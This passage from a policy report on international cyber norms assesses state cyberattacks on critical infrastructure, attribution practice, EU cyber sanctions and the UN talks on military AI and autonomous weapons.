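The totals are weak evidence about compliance, so individual cases are a better test. The table below assesses six of them against norm (f), the norm against unlawfully damaging another country's critical infrastructure. None of the governments blamed in these cases has publicly accepted responsibility.

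| Operation | State blamed | Critical infrastructure | Harm intended | Unlawful | Breach of norm (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power cuts, December 2015 | Russia | Yes | Yes | On most views | Clear |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russia | Some of the victims | Yes in Ukraine, uncertain elsewhere | On many views | Clear in Ukraine |
| Iranian petrol stations, October 2021 | Israel | Probably | Yes | Disputed | Arguable |
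| Viasat, February 2022 | Russia | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Arguable |
| Volt Typhoon, disclosed in 2023 | China | Yes | No damage so far | Disputed | No |
| Polish energy sector, December 2025 | Russia | Yes | Yes | On most views | Clear |

On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the norms. The same day, intruders took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also erased files and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not get through. Staff restored power within hours by operating equipment manually. Rottinger and colleagues attribute the attack to Unit 74455 of Russia's military intelligence service, also known as Sandworm.

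Russia denied involvement and did not argue that the distributors were military targets. It might have made that argument, because it had occupied Crimea since 2014 and was involved in the fighting in eastern Ukraine, but there is no public evidence that the power cuts served a military purpose. If the attribution is right, cutting the power was close to the conduct that norm (f) most obviously forbids.

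NotPetya was malware that spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but its victims had no way to recover theirs. It hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and energy companies, then spread to firms abroad, including the Danish shipping group Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion.

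The attackers clearly meant to destroy data in Ukraine, but they may not have intended the damage elsewhere. On a narrow reading of "intentionally", norm (f) covers the damage in Ukraine but possibly not the damage abroad, even though the latter was a foreseeable result of releasing self-spreading malware. The legal case is also less clear than the political one. When Britain blamed Russia in February 2018, a minister said the attack showed disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty. Three months later, the British attorney general denied that sovereignty was a separate rule that a cyber operation could break.

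The Iranian case tests the norm on an operation attributed to an ally of the United States. In October 2021 a cyberattack disabled the payment system that Iranians use to buy subsidised petrol. The attack affected about 4,300 filling stations, and restoring full service took 12 days. Two American defence officials anonymously told The New York Times that Israel was responsible, which is weaker evidence than a formal attribution with technical details.

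If Israel carried out the operation, it intentionally disrupted a fuel supply that civilians depended on. Whether that broke international law depends on which state's view one takes. Under Costa Rica's position, it violated Iran's sovereignty, while under Israel's own, which focuses on physical harm, it may have broken no rule. Russia could use Israel's reasoning to excuse an attack on another country's fuel system. Later attacks took place in open conflict. SIPRI's *Cyber and digital technologies* describes "coordinated digital retaliation" between Iran and Israel during their confrontation in 2025.

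The Viasat attack came about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Attackers broke into the management system of Viasat's satellite internet network and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, so it was a plausible military target, but households in several other European countries also lost their connections. A German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept generating electricity.

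A lawyer could conclude that the attack was proportionate under the law of war. But the invasion violated the UN Charter's ban on force, and the norm's phrase "contrary to its obligations under international law" is so general that it more naturally includes that ban. On that reading, an operation in support of the invasion also breached the norm. Any other attack on critical infrastructure by an aggressor would be a breach too, even if the law of war allowed the target.

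Microsoft gave the name Volt Typhoon to a group it linked to the Chinese state. In February 2024 the United States and several allies reported that the group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases at least five years earlier. Much of what the group did had little value for espionage, so they concluded that it was preparing to cause disruption in a crisis. China denied responsibility.

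The group did not damage or impair the services those networks supported, so it did not breach norm (f), even if its access was unlawful. The United States may have done something similar. The New York Times reported in June 2019 that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid, but President Trump denied it. Several states seem to want the option of disrupting a rival's infrastructure, and norm (f) does not prohibit them from preparing to do so.

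### The attack on Poland's energy sector

Poland is the clearest recent case because its investigators published so much evidence. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), the attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. All the attacks were purely destructive and came during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures.

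The attackers used default passwords to log in to the control equipment at the wind and solar farms. They loaded corrupted firmware onto some controllers, making them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. Grid operators lost remote contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska concluded that the Polish power system would not have been destabilised even if all 30 farms had stopped.

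The large heat plant escaped serious damage because its security software blocked a data-erasing program. Intruders had been inside its network months earlier, though investigators could not fully confirm that they were the same people. At the smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents, the attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. They got in through a private mobile data network linking connected devices, a method CERT Polska had never seen in a real attack. The operators responded quickly, which kept the outage short and prevented a loss of heating.

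Nobody lost heat or power, but the attackers destroyed controllers, and norm (f) covers damage to critical infrastructure as well as impairment. Poland was not at war with Russia, so there is no serious argument that the plants were lawful military targets. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers overlapped heavily with those of a group that security companies call Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. In July 2026 the EU and Britain blamed Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), while Rottinger and colleagues had earlier named Sandworm, which belongs to Russian military intelligence. Which agency did it matters for sanctions, but the Russian state would be responsible under norm (f) either way.

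Some official descriptions overstated what was at risk. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* warned that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. The Polish investigators gave a similar figure, but for customers who received heat.

The victims' own security was also weak. None of the wind and solar farms required a second form of identification for remote access, and investigators said that reusing passwords across sites was common in the industry. Under norm (g), states should protect their own critical infrastructure, and the Polish case suggests that better protection would have prevented more of the damage than another promise by states not to attack it.

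### Ransomware groups and the states that host them

Norm (c) covers groups that governments tolerate. In May 2021 the criminal group DarkSide locked data at Colonial Pipeline, and the company closed the largest fuel pipeline on the American east coast for five days. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to deal with the group because its members were in Russia.

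A host state can answer that it did not know about an attack or lacked the means to act. Russia weakened both excuses in January 2022, when the FSB detained members of another ransomware group, REvil, after an American request. The arrests are good evidence that Russian authorities could find such groups when they wanted to, though they do not prove that Russia knew about each attack in time to stop it. Cooperation broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine in February.

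The 2022 attack on Costa Rica's ministries is harder to judge. The Conti group, which claimed the attack, had publicly declared its support for the Russian government, but neither that statement nor the group's presence in a country shows what officials there knew. Even if norm (c) does not strictly cover extortion by private criminals, a government that ignored a credible notification about such an attack would fall short of the 2021 guidance.

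In many cases investigators cannot say which government they should notify. EuRepoC recorded 41 ransomware attacks in the EU in 2025, of which 23 were publicly linked to a particular group, but mostly without a country of origin. Members of one group may live in several countries and rent servers in others. Rottinger and colleagues call Russia a safe haven for cybercriminals, but they also describe a Russian hosting company that leased internet addresses to criminals through a front company in Britain. In an international operation in November 2025, police took down 1,025 servers and searched premises in Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. A state complies with norm (c) if it acts once it learns of criminals on its territory, even if they had been there for years.

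The European Union and Britain now accuse Russia of more than tolerance. The UK government alleges that Russian intelligence agencies gave criminals intelligence-gathering tasks and used passwords stolen with the Lumma Stealer program for espionage. In EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, the EU refers to groups acting under Russia's "instructions, direction or control", words that closely follow the legal test for treating private conduct as a state's own. If the evidence meets that test, the operations count as Russia's own, and norm (c) is no longer the main question.

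It is difficult to separate state from private action when groups present themselves as patriotic volunteers. In April 2025, a group called Z-Pentest opened a valve at a Norwegian dam and released water for hours before anyone noticed, though nobody was hurt. In December 2025, the United States and its partners said that Z-Pentest's founders had left another group because they were unhappy with the money that group received from Russian military intelligence. This is evidence of a link to the Russian state, but not that the state ordered the attack. If Russia knew about Z-Pentest and left it alone, norm (c) fits the case better than norm (f).

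Other governments have limited means of stopping a group when its host state will not cooperate. In July 2025 police in eleven European countries and the United States acted against NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic. They disabled much of its equipment and made two arrests, but the group was active again within a week.

### The US–Chinese pledge on commercial theft

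The best evidence that hacking fell after a political promise comes from outside the UN. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The promise used the same verbs as norm (f) but covered only two states and one type of theft.

The security company FireEye tested the effect by reviewing 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) identified 262 compromises, meaning successful entries into a victim's network, between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these, 182 were on the networks of American organisations. The monthly number fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

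Most of the fall came before the pledge. It began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The number dropped again shortly before Xi's visit to the United States, possibly because China wanted to avoid an embarrassing discovery.

FireEye credited Xi's moves to centralise control of military hacking and crack down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. It also credited security researchers' public exposure of a Chinese army unit in 2013, the US charges against five Chinese officers for commercial espionage in May 2014, and the US threat of sanctions in 2015. Kevin Mandia, whose company had exposed the army unit, told Fortune (2016) that the exposure, the charges and the threat had all contributed.

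Commentators disagree about which of these factors mattered most. An article in Lawfare argues that the fall in intrusions resulted more from a common interest than from American coercion, because exposing unauthorised hackers helped Xi bring them under control. A writer in The Cipher Brief, describing the American cases in the same FireEye research, reports a steep fall "coinciding with the Xi Agreement". FireEye's timeline supports the first account better for the total number of intrusions. But a later internal FireEye study, described in Lawfare, found that the targeting of Western biotechnology, pharmaceutical and agricultural firms fell dramatically after September 2015. The pledge may therefore have affected the choice of targets even if it did not start the general decline.

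FireEye could see only part of the activity, mainly through its customers and investigations, and may have missed skilled intruders. It also found 13 groups that kept breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. One of them collected data on navigation software from an American technology company. This may not have broken the pledge, because such software has military uses and the pledge did not cover spying for national security. Outsiders who detect a theft usually cannot see how the thief uses the data.

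The restraint did not last. In 2018 American officials accused China of breaking the pledge, and that December the Justice Department charged two men with stealing business secrets on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. According to RUSI, the restraint collapsed only a few months after the pledge. But FireEye's figures suggest that intrusions were still low eight months after it, although this does not prove that China was keeping its word.

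### Whether the norms changed behaviour

The harshest reading of this record is that the norms failed. In The Cipher Brief's *Why Cyber Norms are Dumb and Serve Russian Interests*, James Van de Velde of the US National Intelligence University argues that Russia will break its promises whenever it can do so secretly, while American lawyers will insist that their own government keep its promises. States can see how others behave at sea or in the air but often can't in computer networks, and a victim that detects a breach may stay silent to protect its methods.

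The attacks on Ukraine and Poland support the claim that norm (f) has not stopped Russia. Van de Velde's main example, code that adversaries hide in American infrastructure, is weaker evidence because the norm does not forbid hiding code. He also quotes a 2014 American proposal that lacked the final text's reference to international law. He is right that breaches are hard to detect, but the reported US code in Russia's grid is evidence against his fear that the norm would restrain only the United States. Governments on both sides appear to have kept the option of attacking infrastructure.

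More hopefully, the norms may work slowly, by giving governments a standard for judging one another. *Cybernorms*, by Ferrari, Kumar and colleagues, describes a 2021 workshop in which diplomats, academics and campaigners applied the norms to invented incidents. Participants acknowledged that secrecy weakens the norms and that some countries wait for something bad to happen before adopting them. They still thought the norms had created expectations. But when asked about a case of espionage based on the SolarWinds intrusion, they did not say which state was at fault.

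More governments are now publicly naming the states they hold responsible for cyberattacks, as SIPRI notes, which gives them more opportunities to use the norms. After the Polish attack, the EU called on Russia to follow the UN framework and its norms but did not say which norm Russia had broken, though norm (f) would have fitted. Britain called Russia's behaviour irresponsible in its announcement on the same attack but did not mention the UN norms. Governments may be learning to judge conduct by the norms, but they are doing so unevenly, and their criticism after an attack is not evidence that any state refrained from a later one.

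States may also hold back for reasons that have little to do with the UN. Destructive cyber operations often achieve less than the attackers wanted. Ukrainian distributors restored power within hours in 2015, and the attackers in Poland reached dozens of sites but did not cut off anyone's heat. From October 2022 Russia did far more damage to Ukraine's power system with missiles and drones. A government with those weapons has less reason to spend months preparing a short blackout, and one that is not at war may find access to another country's networks more useful for spying.

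Fear of retaliation may also explain states' restraint. China has not used its alleged access to American infrastructure, as one would expect if it feared the response and wanted to save the option for a war. The threat of sanctions in 2015 may have worked in a similar way. Events in 2026 provide a rough test. The United States began military operations against Iran on 28 February, and EuRepoC found no measurable change in cyber operations against American targets in the first quarter. In the second quarter it recorded more attacks on American critical infrastructure. The later rise fits this explanation, because a government that is already being bombed has less to lose, but hackers may also have needed time to prepare.

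The cases fit these explanations better than the idea that norm (f) directly restrains governments. The most damaging operations hit countries that Russia was fighting or trying to weaken, and the clearest reduction in hacking followed criminal charges, exposure and changes inside China. Norm (f) may still have had a smaller effect. For example, a legal adviser may have cited it to narrow a target list or stop an operation, particularly in a government that expects its conduct to become public. Detecting such an effect would require records of operations that governments rejected, which intelligence agencies rarely release.

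## Public attribution, sanctions and other responses to breaches

A government that believes another state has broken a norm cannot take the case to a UN body for judgement. The Global Mechanism has no power to investigate or punish, and any permanent member of the Security Council, including Russia and China, can veto action there. The injured government has to work out for itself who was responsible, then decide whether to say so publicly and how to respond.

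### From an intrusion to a public accusation

Investigators start with technical evidence, such as the malware, the servers it contacted and the mistakes the intruders made. If this resembles evidence from earlier intrusions, they attribute the intrusion to a named group such as APT28. The name refers to a recurring set of tools and methods and does not by itself identify who employs the intruders. Intelligence agencies then look for the people behind the group, for instance through intercepted messages or informants. According to *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, the most advanced states no longer have difficulty identifying the machines used in an intrusion, but they still struggle to establish which person or state is legally responsible.

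Ministers then decide whether to go public. An accusation can warn other targets and rally allies, but it may also reveal how intelligence agencies got their evidence. In *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, Rupp and Paulus (2023) study cases in which a government uses official channels to disclose information tying an operation to another state. Germany introduced a national attribution procedure in 2021, according to the German government's academy for security policy (BAKS, 2023).

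On 29 April 2025, the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) publicly blamed Russian military intelligence, the GRU, for operations by the group APT28. Since 2021, APT28 had targeted or broken into a dozen French organisations, including public services, companies and a sports body involved in the 2024 Olympics. The French cybersecurity agency published a technical report the same day to help others defend themselves. According to the Kyiv Independent's *France accuses Russia of stepping up cyberattacks since 2021*, this was the first time France had accused Russia on the basis of its own intelligence.

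In 2025, France also blamed the GRU for sabotaging the broadcaster TV5Monde in 2015. It announced no new sanctions, but noted that the EU had already sanctioned people linked to the group. It called the GRU's activities "contrary to the UN norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace", but did not say which norms.

The next French accusation was part of a larger international response. On 13 July 2026 the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) blamed Centre 16 of the FSB for spying on French institutions, including the armed forces ministry, whose email accounts the centre had targeted since 2017. Five French bodies, among them both main intelligence services and the military cyber command, had pooled their work and published a joint technical report. The same day, the EU blamed the centre on behalf of all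 27 members, the EU and Britain announced sanctions, and Germany summoned the Russian ambassador.

### Which rules accusers cite

Finnemore and Hollis (2020) wrote in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* that governments were not invoking international law when they accused other states of cyber operations. In 2023, Rupp and Paulus compared four states and found limited agreement on how to carry out a public attribution. A follow-up study, *The Cyber Normative Power of the Factual* (Paulus, Rupp and Herpig, 2025), covered 164 attributions by Australia, Germany, Japan and the United States and found that practice still varied significantly, with some areas of convergence.

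European governments now refer to the UN framework more readily. RUSI notes that Czechia, like France, has cited violations of the norms. Like the EU in July 2026, France refers to the eleven norms as a whole in its statements, but governments can also name a specific norm. In September 2022 the White House accused Iran of disregarding the norm against damaging critical infrastructure by attacking Albanian government networks.

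The CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva organisation that tracks attacks on hospitals and aid groups, wants governments to say which laws or norms an operation violated when they attribute it. It argues that this would make attributions more transparent and help other countries learn to apply the framework.

In 2026 France accused Russia of activities contrary to the principles of the UN framework, but did not say which activities broke which norms. Its complaint was mainly about espionage, which its own foreign intelligence service had helped investigate and which none of the eleven norms mentions. Other governments therefore cannot tell whether France thinks that stealing defence research breaks a norm or was referring only to Russian sabotage elsewhere in Europe.

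Governments have practical reasons to be vague about which rule was broken. They can expel a diplomat or refuse a visa without identifying a breach, and if they name a rule, other states may hold them to it.

### The EU sanctions regime

In June 2017, EU members agreed on the Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox, a set of joint diplomatic responses to cyberattacks, and in May 2019 they created a legal basis for sanctions. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks threatening the Union* (2019) covers attacks from outside the EU that have a "significant effect". To judge whether an effect is significant, the Council can consider the disruption, the number of people and countries affected, the money lost and the data stolen. A failed attempt counts if it could have had one. Because stolen data counts, the EU can also impose sanctions for espionage.

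All member governments must agree before the EU adds a name to its sanctions list. The EU then bars listed people from entering, freezes any assets they hold in the EU, and forbids EU citizens and companies from giving them money. The Council must give its reasons for a listing and review it if the person or company responds.

Under the 2019 decision, sanctioning someone does not amount to blaming a state. Whether to blame a state remains "a sovereign political decision" for each member. Governments that disagree about Russia's responsibility can therefore still agree to sanction a Russian hacker. But this separation also weakens the connection between the sanctions and the UN norms, which are about what states do.

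| Date | People added | Entities added | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 6 | 3 | Those blamed for several attacks, including NotPetya |
| October 2020 | 2 | 1 | Those blamed for the 2015 attack on the German parliament |
| June 2024 | 6 | 0 | Members of groups including Callisto and Wizard Spider |
| January 2025 | 3 | 0 | GRU officers blamed for attacks on Estonia in 2020 |
| March 2026 | 2 | 3 | Companies in China and Iran, among others |
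| July 2026 | 8 | 4 | GRU officers, cybercriminals, volunteer hackers and hosting companies |

The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists nine people sanctioned in July 2026, but its *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026) added only eight to the cyber sanctions list, bringing it to 27 people and 11 entities. The EU probably sanctioned the ninth person under separate rules on destabilising activities.

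The EU made no new cyber sanctions listings for 44 months after October 2020, a period that included the Viasat attack. It took five years to sanction anyone for the attack on the German parliament. *Attribution* (Bendiek and Schulze, SWP, 2021) examined that case and four others. It found that the EU depended heavily on American and British intelligence and that months or years passed between an incident and sanctions. It recommended common standards of evidence and qualified majority voting, which would stop a single government from blocking a listing.

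The EU adopted its July 2026 sanctions package less than seven months after the attack on Poland's energy sector. The same day, it blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for the attack, but the regulation does not list any of the eight people and four entities as belonging to that centre. Those listed include two GRU officers, two men linked to the Lumma Stealer program, a senior figure in the Conti ransomware operation and the group Z-Pentest. The preamble to the 2019 decision refers to the 2015 UN expert report, but the reasons given for the new listings do not mention any UN norm.

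The Brussels Times' *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions* (2026) reports that eight European governments outside the EU agreed in May to follow its renewed cyber sanctions. Britain sanctioned 24 people and entities in July 2026, including senior GRU figures, according to the law firm Willkie's *UK and EU impose joint sanctions targeting Russian cyber networks* (2026). This was the first time the EU and Britain had adopted cyber sanctions in parallel, according to EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026).

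A travel ban probably matters little to an intelligence officer who has no assets in the EU and no plans to go there. Companies are more exposed because they need customers, bank accounts and equipment. One of those listed in July, the hosting firm ML.Cloud, is registered in Riga, inside the EU. But companies can adapt. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) reports that the United States sanctioned the Russian hosting company Aeza in July 2025 and later sanctioned another British-registered front company and firms in Serbia and Uzbekistan that it accused of trying to evade the measures.

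### Indictments and counter-operations

American prosecutors have charged Chinese, Iranian and Russian hackers whom they are unlikely to arrest. An indictment still restricts where the accused can travel, and it usually gives more detail than a diplomatic statement because prosecutors have to describe offences they believe they can prove. It does not have to cite any rule of international law.

*Protecting Electoral Infrastructure from Russian cyberoperations*, a case study by the Dutch research centre HCSS, considers the side effects of the response to Russian election interference. It links detailed public attribution to a higher burden of proof, since audiences that have seen detailed evidence once may expect it again. It also links indictments to "lawfare escalation", in which each side uses legal proceedings against the other. In a similar case in April 2025, police in Harbin, China,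 announced that they were seeking three people they described as American intelligence agents and accused of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games.

A government can also hack back, for example by disabling the attackers' servers. HCSS lists an overt offensive cyber operation and placing code in critical infrastructure among the responses to Russian interference. Such operations can disrupt an attacker directly, but if the other side copies them, more states will have access to one another's power grids. Police action against criminal servers carries less of that risk where the host country cooperates.

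### Whether accusations build norms

Finnemore and Hollis suggest that public blame changes so little because shaming works best when everyone already accepts the rule. A government accused of torture usually denies the facts or disputes whether they amount to torture, but it does not defend torture. Many rules on cyber operations are less settled, especially between rival blocs, so an accused state has less reason to feel caught breaking one.

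An accusation can act as an "opening bid" for a new norm, according to a paper quoted in a Jotwell review by the law professor Kristen Eichensehr. A state that condemns an operation is proposing, often implicitly, that no state should carry out operations of that type. Other states may accept the proposal, accept it only in some situations or reject it. If enough of them accept it over time, a norm emerges. If they also come to regard the conduct as legally wrong, their accusations can contribute to customary law.

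This theory does not require accusations to deter anyone, and their record as a deterrent is poor. Eight months after France's first accusation, hackers whom European governments link to Russia attacked Poland's energy sector. *Cyber legalism* (Kello, 2021) describes a Western "punishment problem", in which leaders repeatedly warn about attacks and the attacks continue. But Finnemore and Hollis overstate the case when they write that accused states do not change their behaviour. FireEye credited public exposure and criminal charges with helping to reduce Chinese intrusions between 2014 and 2016.

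The February 2025 exchange between the United States and China at the UN about dormant access to critical infrastructure supports the theory better. No UN norm clearly forbids such access, but China did not defend it when accused. Both governments spoke as if it were wrong, though neither showed any sign of giving it up.

A norm also needs support from states outside the dispute. Tonga's joint attribution with Australia and New Zealand suggests smaller countries can take part, but the governments that have aligned with EU sanctions are European neighbours, including Albania and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Their agreement is weak evidence of opinion in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

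*Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* uses EuRepoC data from 2000 to 2023 to argue that Western accusations can gradually shape international practice. Such data can show how often governments accuse one another, but frequent accusations do not show that governments now avoid the conduct they condemn. Vague accusations are also weak attempts to set a norm. When a government complains of espionage, sabotage and election interference in one statement, others cannot easily tell which of these it wants to prohibit, or whether it would accept the same limit itself.

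### Objections from accused states

Accused governments usually deny responsibility or decline to comment. They also complain that accusers don't show their evidence. They can cite the 2015 UN expert report, which says that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts. Russia's proposed norm against unproven accusations reflects the same complaint.

The request for evidence is reasonable, because a mistaken accusation can lead to sanctions or countermeasures against an innocent state. But an intelligence agency that reveals an intercepted message may lose access to later messages. A technical report such as the French agency's lets other defenders search for the same tools without exposing every source, though it may not prove who gave the orders. A guilty government can also keep asking for more proof, however much the accuser publishes.

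Eichensehr proposes a compromise in the Jotwell review, under which states that publicly blame another state would have a legal duty to provide enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. The duty would also protect the process that Finnemore and Hollis describe, since false accusations could mislead others about what states do and consider lawful. States have not accepted such a duty, and it would be hardest on governments whose best evidence is secret.

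### Proposals for an independent attribution body

In 2017 Microsoft and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, each proposed an international organisation to attribute cyberattacks. Microsoft's was partly inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, while RAND's was a consortium of independent experts without government members. Both proposals failed, as did China's and Ghana's in the UN talks.

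An attribution body run by governments could receive secret intelligence, but an accused member could block its findings under the UN's usual consensus rule. A body without government members would be harder to block but would depend largely on what companies and victims chose to share. It could trace servers and compare malware, as advanced states already can, but it would have more trouble proving that an intelligence service ordered the attack.

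Governments also have reasons to keep attribution decisions for themselves. They may want to stay silent during a negotiation or time an accusation to coincide with sanctions. An independent body might publish findings about their own operations. The EU insists that attribution is a sovereign decision, which suggests that reluctance to delegate it extends well beyond the states that Western governments usually accuse.

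Eichensehr (2020) argues that such a body should supplement, not replace, the present system, in which governments, companies and researchers all make attributions. She thinks having many attributors makes accusations more likely to strengthen defences, deter attacks and help avoid conflict.

The attack on Poland shows both the value of that variety and its drawback. Outsiders could examine CERT Polska's technical evidence, but researchers and governments blamed different Russian agencies. An independent body could have compared the evidence for the two conclusions if the intelligence agencies had agreed to share theirs.

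## The lessons drawn from cyber and the record of military AI talks

In January 2023, shortly before the first REAIM summit, Ashley Deeks predicted that talks on military AI would go much as the cyber talks had. Deeks teaches law at the University of Virginia and had recently worked as a lawyer at the US National Security Council. Her prediction was specific enough to check against what governments have done since. Diplomats planning a UN forum on military AI also draw lessons from cyber, mostly about who should belong to it and how it should make decisions.

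### Deeks's five predictions

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite nuclear arms control as evidence that rivals will sometimes limit their most sensitive weapons. Deeks (2023), in *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, rejects the analogy. She gives three reasons in a shorter version of the argument in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead*. AI seems a less tangible threat than nuclear weapons and, for now, a less existential one. The United States and the Soviet Union saw themselves as being in similar positions, while today's leading AI states do not. Governments also closely guard information about how they develop and use AI.

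Governments kept nuclear secrets too, so the difference in secrecy is one of degree. But a rival could detect a nuclear test or count missile silos from a satellite, and it cannot observe a targeting program in these ways.

Deeks thought cyber operations were a better guide and drew five predictions from them:

1. States will not reach a binding global agreement with new rules on autonomous weapons unless there is a major crisis.
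2. They may reach basic agreement on how existing international law applies, but they will continue to dispute it.
3. Close allies can set guardrails for some uses, at least among themselves.
4. The United States, Russia and China might agree not to use autonomous tools in a few very narrow areas, such as nuclear command and control.
5. Individual governments will do most of the work of setting expectations, through statements and indictments.

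She also expected like-minded states to use espionage, covert action, sanctions and prosecutions to slow their adversaries' misuse of AI, as they already do with hacking.

### Gill's comparison of the cyber and autonomous weapons groups

In 2021, Amandeep Gill, an Indian diplomat who had chaired the autonomous weapons group in 2017 and 2018, compared it with the cyber groups and was more hopeful about what such talks could achieve. His group agreed in 2017 that humanitarian law applied to autonomous weapons, while the fifth cyber expert group failed to agree on similar questions that year.

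Gill's group also avoided getting stuck on definitions. In April 2018 delegates listed characteristics that an autonomous weapon might have and tried combining them, without yet choosing any. When they disagreed about whether to regulate the weapons, Gill recorded their views in a chair's summary so that the dispute did not hold up the rest of the group's work. The group agreed on ten guiding principles that year and an eleventh in 2019. But it met for only one or two weeks a year, and engineers and companies did not directly take part in making the rules.

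Gill thought diplomats put too much emphasis on treaties. He proposed dividing the work on cyber norms into three tiers:

- Industry would write most technical standards, such as those for secure software and for reporting vulnerabilities, with governments as observers.
- Industry and governments would together develop norms on tracing attacks and helping victims, which countries would then put into national law.
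- Governments would continue to deal with international law and new norms for states.

For autonomous weapons, he wanted to treat the eleven principles as core norms and add practical understandings on weapons reviews and how people work with AI systems. These could also cover software that only supports decisions. Each government would apply them itself, and other governments' comments would pressure it to do so properly.

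Gill was assessing a process he had run, and its later progress was slow. The group took seven years to get from the eleventh principle to an agreed text on the elements of an instrument. The closest thing to his industry tier came in October 2026, when UNIDIR said it was developing voluntary guidelines for companies that build military AI. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), UNIDIR planned to consult software developers, subcontractors and investors as well as defence technology companies.

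### No binding agreement so far

Deeks's first prediction has held. Governments came closest to disproving it in the autonomous weapons group, which had a mandate from 2023 to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands, as chair, revised a draft from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states supporting negotiations based on this work grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

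On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the draft in the last 15 hours. According to the Post, they removed wording that required weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, along with provisions on ethics and on human review before an attack on a target selected by AI. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

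The convention's members then met in November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states backed a binding instrument. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

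The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) notes that states left open whether future measures would be binding. Accounts differ on how much progress this was. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said that states had agreed to start drafting an instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), campaigners dismiss the agreement as two more years of delay, while the UN's disarmament chief calls it a significant achievement but admits that it could also be seen less favourably. If Thöni is right, states have progressed from listing what an instrument might contain to writing one, but the opponents have not accepted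 that it should bind them.

The lack of a treaty after less than four years is only modest evidence for Deeks's reasoning, because that is a short time to expect one. Her exception for a major crisis also makes the prediction hard to disprove. The United States used AI software to help identify targets in Iran in early 2026, and governments discussed the case in Geneva that June, but the opponents of binding rules did not change their minds. A defender of the prediction could say that the crisis was too small or the wrong kind.

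The prediction also covers only a global agreement. The states that want binding rules could write a treaty without the opponents, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. That would be consistent with what Deeks wrote, but it tends to be easy to overlook when using the cyber analogy, because states have never tried it for cyber operations between governments. Such a treaty might also lose members. By December 2025, several members of the mine treaty reportedly intended to leave.

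### Existing law and the change in the American vote

For autonomous weapons, the second prediction mostly described what had already happened, since states had agreed years earlier that existing law applied. Military AI in general was a better test of the prediction. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) extended that agreement to military AI in general, and HCSS reports the vote as 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions.

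The table shows an earlier committee vote on that text and three Assembly votes a year later. The figures are from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
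| First Committee, November 2024 | Military AI | 165 | 2 | 6 | Russia, North Korea |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | Military AI | 167 | 5 | 5 | Russia, North Korea, United States, Israel, Burundi |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | The same five and Belarus |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | The same five, Argentina, Britain, the Central African Republic and France |

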